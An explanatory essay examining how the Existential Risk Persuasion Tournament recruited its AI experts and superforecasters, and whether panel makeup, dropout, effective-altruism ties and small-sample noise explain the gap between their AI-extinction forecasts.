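# Who the experts and superforecasters were in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and whether panel makeup explains its AI-risk results

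## How the tournament chose its experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise on threats to humanity, from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were specialists in artificial intelligence (AI), biological risk, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. The rest were "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Both groups estimated the probability of catastrophe and extinction over the coming decades, explained their reasons in writing and tried to persuade one another.

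Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters. The experts were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI.

People argue over the AI figures. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A fall in the population below 5,000 counted as extinction. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the median was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI.

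A second pair of numbers in circulation, 6% and 1%, are the medians for human extinction from all causes combined, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, at one point recalled them as the AI figures in a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024).

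The groups were closer on how fast AI would improve. The AI experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected one in 2060. They disagreed again about economic growth. The experts gave a 25% chance that world output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. So they disagreed less about whether powerful AI is coming than about its effects. Critics have attributed the disagreement to who took part, arguing either that the superforecasters knew little about AI or that the experts came from a small circle that was already worried. Both criticisms depend on how FRI chose its participants, and it chose the two groups quite differently.

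The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast independently. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged the superforecaster teams with the expert teams. In the fourth, each merged team read other teams' forecasts and could update once more. Matt Clancy reports in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

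Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and catastrophe, along with a random subset of 45 shorter-run questions. For the shorter-run questions, FRI set aside grant money to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, under a scoring rule designed to reward accurate probabilities. A bonus for being right about 2100 would motivate nobody, so for the long-run questions FRI also asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and rewarded them for coming close, a method called reciprocal scoring. The 3% and 0.38% figures come instead from what participants said they themselves believed, which earned no reward.

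### Recruiting the experts

FRI had no register of existential-risk experts to sample from, and Karger acknowledged that it had no good definition of an expert either. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the team approached people in academic labs, industry and think tanks who had experience with AI, climate change, biological risk or nuclear risk. It also asked its professional contacts to forward the invitation to experts they knew. In its main report on the tournament, FRI adds that it directly contacted organisations working on existential risk and advertised on blogs and Twitter.

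One of those advertisements appeared in *open thread 222* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a large following among people interested in forecasting and existential risk. The organisers wanted people "familiar with x-risk" who could spare about three hours a week for a few months. Those selected would get $2,000 to $10,000, and some people could win $2,000 just for applying. According to the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, participants would work in teams with superforecasters and compete on both accuracy and the persuasiveness of their reasoning.

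A machine-learning researcher who thinks talk of extinction is silly could have answered that notice, but seems less likely to have done so. The pay probably had a similar effect. Three hours a week over four months is about 50 hours, so the offer came to between $40 and $200 an hour, which is attractive to a graduate student but less so to a senior researcher at a large AI company.

FRI also advertised on the online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and has many members who work on existential risk. Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological-risk results with FRI, confirmed this when a reader asked about the sample. She and FRI said that several recruitment channels were close to EA or dealt directly with existential risk, and that they expected the tournament's biorisk experts to be more worried about catastrophe than, for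 example, attendees of the Global Health Security Conference. They made no such statement about the AI experts, but the channels were largely the same and probably had a similar effect.

About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history. Where they disagreed, a third rater decided after a group discussion. FRI offered places to the applicants rated most expert. It allocated places to each field roughly in proportion to the number of questions on it, so AI, which had more questions than climate change, got more experts.

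The experts were screened, although critics call them self-selected. Only about one in six applicants got in, and the analysts judged them on their careers; opinions about risk were not among the stated criteria. But this kind of screening cannot correct for who applied. If worried researchers were more likely to apply than unworried ones with equally good publications, picking the best-published applicants would still leave FRI with a worried panel.

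Karger agreed, calling the experts "in many ways a convenience sample", meaning people who could be reached and were willing to take part, and describing the recruitment as somewhat ad hoc. In the first appendix to its report, FRI similarly warned that nobody can claim the experts who signed up represent the experts in their fields, and it discussed how hard recruiting them had been. Karger said that if he did it again, he would like to sample from a group of about 2,000 people chosen in a well-defined way, following the example of the research group AI Impacts, whose surveys start from a list of computer-science authors. Many people don't respond to such surveys, but the population they were drawn from is known. The XPT had no such list, so nobody can calculate a response rate for its AI experts or compare those who took part with those who did not.

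### Counting the panels

The 80 experts in FRI's report were 32 AI experts, 15 general experts on long-run risks to humanity, 12 biorisk experts, 12 nuclear experts and 9 climate experts. The analysts who chose the participants also assigned them to these fields.

Williams correctly gives the totals as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Other accounts by FRI reverse them. Hadshar gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and so does the page that introduces the series of forum posts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The expert counts for the five fields in the report add up to 80, which leaves 89 of the 169 participants as superforecasters. Williams also separately records that 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start of the tournament.

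Williams counts 14 biorisk experts, but the report lists 12, and she does not explain the difference. This discrepancy does not affect the AI results.

The 15 general experts matter more here because AI risk is a large part of what people in their field study. FRI did not class them as AI experts, and their forecasts are not part of the 3% median, which comes from a group of at most 32 people.

According to a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, who cited the report, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Among biorisk experts, 14 filled in the first survey and 7 filled in the last. Karger thought this was a big problem for measuring persuasion, since experts who left had no chance to change their minds on the record. He worried much less about the medians. The participants who stayed hardly changed their forecasts, and he thought those who left would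 not have changed theirs much either, so the final numbers should be about the same as if everyone had stayed. That seems reasonable, but it applies only to people who had already joined.

### How superforecasters qualified

FRI and Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, jointly recruited the superforecasters based on their forecasting scores. According to Williams, each had either been identified as a superforecaster in a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues or had since been among the top performers in Good Judgment's short-run tournaments.

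The superforecasters got that label because, over a year or two, they had very accurately answered questions such as who would win a foreign election, what the price of gold would be, or whether a certain country would see protests. Karger pointed to research showing that superforecasters remain accurate on questions like these, so their earlier results were not just luck.

A record built on questions that resolve within about two years may reveal little about how well someone can forecast AI extinction by 2100. Williams and FRI treat this as an open question. Karger raised another difficulty when he explained why the project interested him. Most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions where the true answer lies between 20% and 80%. Someone can be excellent in that range and have had hardly any practice at telling a 0.4% risk from a 4% one, which is roughly the gap between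 the two panels on AI extinction.

Superforecasters did not need to know anything about AI. They qualified on forecasting accuracy alone, so some of the 89 may have known the field well while others were new to it. The experts qualified through their publications and work history, and did not need to have made any forecasts that were scored. This design suited FRI's aim of having the groups teach each other something, but it makes it harder to tell why they disagreed, because the panels differed in both knowledge of the subject and forecasting skill.

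### What FRI has published about the panels' makeup

In the report, FRI describes the expert sample as drawing heavily on the EA community. About 42% of experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Also, 44% of experts and 11% of superforecasters reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk.

Critics quote the meetup figure, but it is a crude measure. It counts someone who went once out of curiosity the same as a committed member, and leaves out someone who works for an EA-funded organisation but avoids social events. It also covers all 80 experts, so the share among the 32 AI experts could be well above or below 42%. Still, the gap between 42% and 9% is too wide to be explained by the wording of the question. By this measure, most experts had no link to EA, but experts were between four and five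 times as likely as superforecasters to have one.

People who study existential risk for a living spend hundreds of hours a year on it, so high hours among the experts are partly a result of what makes someone an expert. It is perhaps more surprising that 56% of the experts spent less than 200 hours a year, or about four hours a week. Some of them were presumably specialists in fields such as machine learning or climate science who did not consider their daily work to be about existential risk.

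Karger also thought the experts were younger than the word "expert" suggests, though he gave no ages. FRI has published a breakdown for only one field, biorisk, and it supports his view. Of the 14 biorisk experts Williams describes, eight were graduate students, four were policy researchers, two were medical doctors and one was a professor, with some holding more than one role. Six worked on health security, one specialized in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering.

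FRI has published no such list for the 32 AI experts. In the report, FRI mentions well-published AI researchers from top-ranked industrial and academic labs, but not how many of the 32 fit that description. When the reader of Williams's post asked about the biorisk experts' employers and seniority, FRI declined to name institutions and roles, citing confidentiality. Confidentiality is a fair reason not to name a participant's employer, but it would hardly prevent FRI from publishing a simple count by type of work.

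The most useful count would be how many of the AI experts worked on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, rather than on other machine-learning research. People often go into safety work because they already think the danger is serious, so a panel of safety researchers might give a very different median from a panel of, for example, computer-vision researchers, even if both consisted of first-rate scientists. The mix matters a good deal in a panel this small. With 32 forecasts, the median lies halfway between the sixteenth and the seventeenth, and swapping four or five worried members for unworried ones would shift it that many places down the list. How far the 3% would then drop, whether to 2% or to near the superforecasters' figure, depends on how tightly the forecasts cluster around the middle.

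## What the report's subgroup figures show

The two criticisms of the panels lead to different predictions about which experts should worry most. On AI questions, FRI counted specialists in nuclear weapons or pandemics as non-domain experts and put the 15 general existential-risk experts in a separate group. If knowing about AI makes people worry, the AI experts should give higher figures than the non-domain experts, whose figures should be closer to the superforecasters'. If belonging to the existential-risk community makes people worry, the general experts should give the highest figures, and the non-domain experts' figures could be close to the AI experts' because FRI recruited both groups through much the same channels.

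Hadshar's write-up of the AI results gives medians for only two of the four groups, the superforecasters and the AI experts. We would expect the AI experts' medians to be higher under either explanation, so these figures can't be used to choose between the explanations. The size of the gap between the two groups depends heavily on the date.

| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters (88 forecasts) | AI experts (29 forecasts) | Ratio |
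|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

A ratio that shrinks this quickly suggests that the groups disagree partly about when AI becomes dangerous.

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed before they met. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview, Karger said that in the first stage, when participants forecast privately, the medians for 2100 were 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. The experts' median halved over the tournament. Karger was reluctant to call this persuasion, since news about AI safety at the time might also have reassured people. Either way, the experts' high initial forecast did not come from discussions with one another in the team stages.

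Even a comparison of all four medians would have limits. General existential-risk experts have usually read a great deal about AI risk, so a high figure from them would fit either explanation. In the individual forecasts that FRI released, their answers for 2100 were closer together than any other group's. That could be because they share a community outlook, or just because they have read the same literature.

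A low figure from the non-domain experts would be more informative. Many of them presumably had the same EA ties as the AI experts, so if they had agreed with the superforecasters, community membership would look like a poor explanation of the disagreement between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, recruited through an online platform. Their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, so people can evidently arrive at a figure like the experts' without AI expertise or any contact with EA. But when FRI showed the same people a list of rare events with their true probabilities, their median fell to one in 30 million. FRI had not tried this on the experts or superforecasters when Karger described it.

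The most direct test of the EA explanation would be to split the AI forecasts by whether the forecaster had attended an EA meetup, but FRI appears not to have published that split. Attendees were a minority of the experts, but their forecasts could still keep the median high. Suppose 42% of the AI experts had attended a meetup, the same share as among all experts, and all of them gave more than 3%. Then only about one in seven of the other AI experts would need to give more than 3% for the median to stay where it is. Without the published split, nobody outside FRI can tell whether the real figures are similar.

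### Sampling noise in a small panel

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the report's 95% confidence intervals for extinction from all causes surprisingly narrow. The upper end was about twice the lower end for superforecasters, three times for domain and non-domain experts, and five times for general experts. Another reader replied that the intervals cover only the uncertainty about each group's median and leave out how unsure the individual forecasters were.

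A calculation gives a similar interval for the AI experts. If FRI had drawn its 32 AI experts at random from a large population, each expert's answer would have had an even chance of falling below the population's median, so the number of answers below it would behave like the number of heads in 32 coin tosses. Ten heads or fewer come up about 2.5% of the time, and so do 22 or more. The population's median would therefore have about a 95% chance of lying between the 11th and 22nd answers, ranked from lowest to highest.

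Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. With their answers ranked in order, the median is the 15th, and the 10th and 20th answers mark the ends of a confidence interval for the median of about 94%. One part of a later survey had 21 experts, and there the 6th and 16th answers would give an interval of about 97%.

The width of the interval from the 10th to the 20th answer depends on how the answers are spread. In the released forecasts, two AI experts were far below the rest. The other 27 were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.1% and near certainty, with about nine experts in each tenfold range. The interval therefore runs roughly from a little under 1% to about 11%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below it, so chance in which experts were sampled is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

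To lower the experts' median from 3% to 0.38%, which is about eight places down the list, FRI would have had to replace about eight of the 14 experts above the median with people who gave less than 0.38%. Replacing four or five would have lowered the median only to about 1%. A modest tilt in recruitment could therefore explain a good part of the difference, but only a strong tilt could explain all of it.

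The interval covers only chance variation in who was sampled, assuming every AI expert was equally likely to end up in the panel. It doesn't account for selection bias. If FRI's channels mostly reached worried researchers, recruiting 3,000 experts in the same way would make the interval very narrow but leave the median just as far off.

FRI's figures give a small example of how much a panel's membership can affect its median. Among the 21 AI experts who answered FRI's post-tournament survey, the median tournament forecast was 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, it was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Leaving out eight experts and ten superforecasters lowered the two medians by a third or more, even though nobody had changed a forecast.

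### Forecasts that assume advanced AI arrives

Superforecasters might give low figures because they underestimate AI progress. To check this, we can use the post-tournament survey, in which FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. FRI defined AGI as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transform the world to a comparable degree. It separately asked them to assume "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output in some year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%.

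| Median probability | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Assuming AGI by 2070 reduces the ratio from about 9 to 6. Taken at face value, the superforecasters' slower timelines account for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of 6 comes from the groups' disagreement about what would happen once AGI exists.

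Even the factor of 1.5 is doubtful, because the two rows may measure different things. The first row is about extinction caused by AI. For the second, as Hadshar quotes the question, participants were asked only for "the probability of human extinction", with no mention of AI as the cause. Anyone who read that literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. In the main tournament, the median forecasts for extinction from all causes by 2100 were 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, the same as the figures in the second row. This may be a coincidence, particularly as the 6% came from experts in every field. But if participants read the question literally, the assumption of AGI barely changed their forecasts, and slower timelines explain almost none of the gap.

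Assuming transformative AI narrows the gap further, to a ratio of 3. This fits the large disagreement about economic growth, since assuming transformative AI means assuming the explosive growth that most superforecasters thought very unlikely. Oddly, the experts' median is lower here (3%) than under AGI (6%), but with 23 answers, many of them probably round numbers, the difference may not mean much.

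The two groups' forecasts are also closer for later deadlines. Extending the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' figure conditional on AGI but raises the experts' only from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters seem to expect any disaster to unfold slowly even after AGI arrives, whereas the experts place nearly all of the danger in the first few decades.

These answers are evidence against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, that superforecasters gave low figures because they had not noticed how fast AI was moving. Superforecasters may still not have known, or not have accepted, the arguments for how an advanced system might cause extinction. Selection would also produce these answers if the expert panel attracted people who already thought AGI would be dangerous soon after it arrived.

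### Predicting what other people would say

FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-run forecasts. The reasoning is that someone who understands a question well should also be able to predict how other careful people will answer it.

Some evidence suggests that the incentive works. Karger described an experiment in which his team divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups and asked them short-run questions. One group had no incentive, another earned money for answers close to the truth, and the third earned money for answers close to what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid group. The experiment did not include questions about 2100.

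In the XPT, the superforecasters and experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts tended to give lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, 16 people, had a median of 0.088% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. The top fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, which was less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts and below the median for all superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe by 2100, the top fifth of AI experts gave 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts.

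The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people, so this is weaker support for the superforecasters than it appears. With five answers, even the range from the lowest to the highest would contain the population's median only about 94% of the time.

The scores also favoured superforecasters for a reason that may have little to do with judgement. According to Hadshar, the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts, and superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply have known their colleagues.

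Participants with low forecasts may have had a similar advantage, because people often assume that others think as they do. A participant who assumed this and whose own figure was 0.4% would have predicted the superforecasters' figure almost perfectly, while one at 20% would have missed badly. Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The same people were extreme in their own long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones. Karger and colleagues interpret this as participants looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and doing so more freely when no result was going to embarrass them.

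That is a more serious criticism of the worried experts than being bad at guessing colleagues' opinions. But a researcher could be wrong about how many people share the concern and still be right about the danger from AI. Forecasting accuracy has not settled the matter so far either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that short-run accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk.

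### Comparing AI with other risks

The experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts for "non-anthropogenic" extinction, meaning extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. The experts' median for 2100 was about 0.004%, and the superforecasters' was 0.0043%. These forecasts did not fit Karger's idea, before the tournament, that the experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they had less practice with small probabilities.

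The experts gave a probability of one in 25,000 in one case, which is useful evidence that they were not uniformly alarmist. It is less useful for judging their AI forecasts. Forecasters can estimate asteroid risk from millions of years of impacts, so two groups with very different outlooks may agree simply because they start from the same record. There is no such record for AI, so forecasters' outlooks can influence their answers much more.

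Nuclear war is a closer comparison, since it also depends on human decisions and has never caused human extinction. Nuclear experts put the chance that it will by 2100 at 0.5%, and superforecasters put it at 0.07%. The experts' estimate was about 7 times higher, close to the ratio of 8 on AI. The gap on AI is far larger in percentage points, but relative to the superforecasters, the AI experts were not unusually worried. So the difference between the groups probably isn't specific to AI. FRI's recruitment channels may have drawn worried people in both fields, or specialists in a danger may generally rate it higher than outsiders do.

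Participants who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger suggested that some people see the world as fragile and others as resilient, whatever the threat. He added that the correlation could also have a more specific cause, since someone who expects AI to help people make weapons would raise all three estimates. If general outlook is the main cause, it matters a good deal whether the recruiting reached pessimists or optimists, and teaching the superforecasters more about AI would probably have changed their forecasts less than critics suppose.

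The superforecasters did not dismiss AI either. They rated it about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, they gave AI the largest share, as the experts did. They put nuclear war first only once, in the final survey, when they divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world that did not yet spend anything on preventing catastrophes.

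## What critics and participants said about the panels, and the institute's replies

FRI released its results in July 2023, and some of the first criticism came from participants. Peter McCluskey, who joined as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023) that he had encountered nobody with much expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. He considered the experts more competent in their fields than pundits and politicians, but thought their forecasts might be only a little better than random guesses. He suspected that the tournament offered too little money and prestige to attract the best people.

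### What the panels knew about AI

McCluskey also criticized his own panel, the superforecasters. He wrote that many of them suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who could not see how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable.

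McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament. Another participant described their team as about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. If FRI spread the fields evenly across teams, an expert team of that size had about five AI experts, and McCluskey would have had to guess their qualifications from what they wrote. FRI says the panel included well-published researchers from leading labs. One commenter claimed to have been a superforecaster and to have a doctorate in machine learning.

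McCluskey also admits that he had spent so long on LessWrong, an online forum where worry about AI is common, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think the recent advances were hype. He may therefore have been quick to take disagreement for ignorance. He was right that the advances were more than hype, since AI progress did not stall after 2022. But even if ignorance was mainly a problem among the superforecasters, they were about as accurate overall as the domain experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

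A commenter who said he was the man with the question about causality later explained why he was still sceptical. He listed about a dozen things that would have to happen before AI could kill everyone. Among other things, developers would have to build systems far beyond human ability, robots would have to become cheap and widespread, governments would have to hand over control, and monitoring would have to fail. He said that the sceptics and the worried could be as far apart as 1% and 30% just because one side gave each step about 70% and the other about 90%. His figures are about right, since twelve steps at 70% each multiply to 1.4%, and twelve at 90% multiply to 28%.

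Multiplying probabilities like this can easily give too low an answer. Each probability should assume that all the earlier steps have happened, and monitoring is more likely to fail in a world where AI runs most of the economy. Another participant thought people find this hard to imagine and drift towards 50% at each step. Still, a reading course in machine learning would not necessarily settle the disagreement described in the list.

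Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also had doubts about the experts. He put the risk of AI extinction at 33%, so the results were awkward for him. In an essay also released as the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), he suggested that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments for AI extinction. He thought this might include the "AI experts", if they were people who make robot arms. He also doubted that even a clever person could absorb the topic in a couple of months of discussion, alongside many other questions.

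However, a Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the institute's announcement, thought the wording of questions had swayed the experts less than the public because most experts already had considered views. A participant recalled that their team had discussed many ways AI might cause extinction, and that the organisers had handed out risk estimates by well-known people worried about such risks, such as the philosopher Toby Ord.

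Alexander's doubt is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that the experts came from EA, since someone active in EA has probably heard the case for AI extinction many times. The 32 AI experts may have included both newcomers to the argument and long-standing believers, but more of one group would mean fewer of the other.

One participant agreed with McCluskey that knowledge was lacking, but saw the lack among those worried about AI. In this person's experience, most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning and had not dealt with serious critics of their position. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an exchange that fits this account. An expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they made no progress.

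According to McCluskey, the AI experts also lowered their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million during the persuasion stages. People with a firm grasp of AI economics would presumably not have changed their forecast by a factor of more than 50.

Machine learning may not be the right expertise for judging AI risk. One reader of the AI results argued that expertise counts for more on AI than in geopolitics, partly because forecasters have fewer past cases to go by. Another answered that an AI would have to win some kind of struggle with humanity to cause extinction. This reader argued that software specialists are not experts in weapons or in how governments handle threats, and that superforecasters probably know more about geopolitics.

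The superforecasters who explained themselves in comments did rely on this sort of argument. The one who claimed a doctorate in machine learning pointed out that the personal computer took decades to show up in productivity statistics, and that an AI would need people to maintain its power plants. Another stressed that 5,000 survivors is so few that an AI would have to find every desert nomad, Amazonian tribe and billionaire in a bunker. This superforecaster still gave about 3%, the same as the median AI expert.

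The difficulty of killing the last few thousand people can't explain much of the gap, though. The AI experts' median forecast was eight times the superforecasters' for extinction, and still almost six times theirs for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, where that difficulty doesn't matter. The arguments about slow adoption and human resistance apply to both outcomes and could explain more of the gap.

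### Participants who doubted they belonged

Several people who said they had taken part questioned whether FRI had chosen the right participants. Their comments are anonymous or nearly so, and nobody has verified them. One wrote that FRI had apparently counted them as a superforecaster, "but I'm really not". They recalled a teammate who believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world, and estimated that only a third of the group joined the discussion. Others described illogical answers, such as a higher probability of something happening by 2030 than by 2050. One forecaster apparently predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. A participant who had seen similar answers concluded that FRI had not been very strict in choosing superforecasters.

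Two more commenters had joined the tournament through the notice on Astral Codex Ten. One, a software engineer with no forecasting experience, was surprised to get in and supposed that FRI had counted him as an expert. The other, who was neither an academic nor a superforecaster, finished the first stage, then lost interest and asked to withdraw.

FRI appears not to have answered these claims directly. It says it recruited superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc. based on their scores, and that people who filled in the *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* were applying for the other places. The commenter who felt wrongly labelled a superforecaster may have misunderstood which panel they were on, in which case the problem would be with the expert panel instead.

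Even wrongly labeling several people as superforecasters would not have moved the group's median much. Suppose ten of the 89 were mislabeled, and that they gave the ten lowest forecasts of extinction from AI. Removing them would move the median from the 45th-lowest forecast to the 50th-lowest.

FRI's figures suggest how much the median would rise if it moved up five places. Ten superforecasters skipped the post-tournament survey, and excluding them lowers the median from 0.38% to 0.225%. Removing ten people can move the median down by at most five places. If the forecasts just above the median are spread out about as much as those just below it, moving up five places would give a median of around 0.6%, or perhaps a little more, which is still only about a fifth of the AI experts' 3%.

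This is also a pessimistic assumption, because careless forecasters are unlikely to all err in the same direction. For example, someone who thinks only God can end humanity will give a very low estimate, while someone who expects fewer than 100 more births should, to be consistent, give a very high one.

Mistakes on the expert panel would matter more because it was smaller. Removing five people from the top half of the AI experts who answered the extinction question would lower the median by two and a half places, to roughly 1.6%, given how those forecasts are spread. McCluskey counts 27 such experts and Hadshar 29, but the median moves the same number of places either way. Removing the software engineer would not have made a difference, because he gave 3%.

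Karger did respond to a related complaint, that many participants made little effort. He had read the discussions as they happened, and he told Rodriguez and Harris that the quality varied a lot. Some discussions were excellent, and others reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand. But he had seen high-quality engagement from every group, and he believed that no other study of these risks had got as much out of experts and superforecasters. He added that critics can always say participants should have spent longer on a question. That is fair, but readers still can't tell from his reply how many of the panelists behind the 0.38% estimate were paying attention.

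### Whether the experts were selected for concern

The main evidence for this criticism is the large share of experts with EA ties, which the Forecasting Research Institute's own report documents. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested that the experts were also selected by personality. The reader argued that spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but rather odd for an academic, so the academics who agree may be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone this century. As support, the reader pointed to the difficulty of recruiting experts and to how many of them left.

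The reader also suggested that FRI give participants a standard personality test to see whether openness is correlated with high forecasts. FRI could also recruit lecturers and doctoral students from unrelated fields, who would give up just as much time, and compare their forecasts with the experts'. If these recruits were as worried as the experts, willingness to join such a project would look more important than knowledge of AI.

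Without such a check, the suggestion is plausible but has little support. One participant replied that they had kept going because they had made a commitment, wanted the world to have more forecasting and liked the money. That explains why they stayed, but the suggestion was mainly about who joins.

A participant who said they had been a biology expert admitted that on AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting". If many of FRI's experts from other fields did the same, their AI forecasts partly reflect their teammates' opinions. Comparing their forecasts with those of the AI experts would then be a weaker test than it appears, even though both groups made the same odd choice and only one specialises in AI.

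The nuclear war figures are evidence against the view that the experts were simply repeating EA opinion. In *The Precipice* (2020), which many people in EA have read, Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%. As another reader of the announcement noted, the XPT's nuclear experts gave a much higher figure, about 0.5% by 2100, even though they were forecasting extinction, a narrower outcome than existential catastrophe. On AI, the experts' figure was lower than Ord's 10%, but that comparison is looser because his figure includes outcomes in which people survive without control over their future.

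Dropout probably had little effect on the published medians, though it could have acted as a second round of selection, since 51% of experts left. McCluskey says 71 of the tournament's 80 experts answered the AI extinction question. About 41 experts dropped out, so at least 32 of them must have left a forecast that FRI still counted, although they could no longer revise it.

The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, also had the report evaluated. In a later notice under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) announcement, it said it had used an AI model to compare the report with the version published in a journal. The comparison suggested that some changes might reflect the evaluators' comments, but that FRI had not adopted several larger suggestions, including a request for more statistical inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that the comparison could be wrong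 or the suggested changes unwarranted. More inference would help in judging a median based on fewer than 30 people, though it could not show who had declined to apply.

### People who stayed away

Selection could also have produced a panel of experts less worried than their colleagues. Karger himself told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the experts who fear AI most may have felt they had no time for about 50 hours of forecasting when they could be working to reduce the danger.

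Superforecasters had told him the opposite. When he was recruiting, three said they didn't want to join because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real, and they preferred to do crosswords or read. So the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

Three refusals are too few to matter by themselves, since adding three forecasts at the very bottom would lower the superforecasters' median by one and a half places in the ranking. It is not known how many others felt the same and never replied. A few extra forecasts would change the experts' median more. Five additional experts, all more worried than the median, would raise it by two and a half places, to near 6%, while five unworried ones would lower it to about 1.6%. Both of Karger's examples imply that the true gap between the two groups is wider than the published one,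 whereas the critics who point to EA think it is narrower.

The balance of the panels may also have held down the experts' figures. McCluskey noted that superforecasters were more persistent and generally made up more than 55% of the people answering a question. The AI extinction question was answered by 88 superforecasters and 71 experts from all fields, and one optional question about computing power by 33 superforecasters and 7 experts. He expected this imbalance to produce something like mild peer pressure against the AI experts' position. The results are consistent with that, since the AI experts' median fell by half during the tournament while the superforecasters moved slightly further away from them. McCluskey saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know, and he wondered whether most of the changes of mind came from uninformed people persuading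 one another.

Karger, who had conceded that the recruitment was ad hoc, said FRI had also learned from experts dropping out. For a later study of nuclear risk, it set out to survey about 100 experts instead of asking them for four months of their time.

But he was not very concerned that the most worried experts were missing, because the XPT experts' figures were close to those from earlier studies that had asked experts for estimates. The strength of this defence depends on who supplied the earlier figures. Some came from people who work on existential risk, such as Ord. Their agreement with the XPT's experts adds little support, because they probably entered the field for the same reasons that worried people joined the tournament.

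Surveys of published machine-learning researchers are better evidence. They draw their samples from lists of authors rather than through EA channels, and they take far less time than a tournament, so a researcher too busy for the XPT could still have answered one. If busy experts were much more worried than the rest, the surveys should have produced clearly higher figures, and they didn't. Karger therefore answers this particular concern reasonably well.

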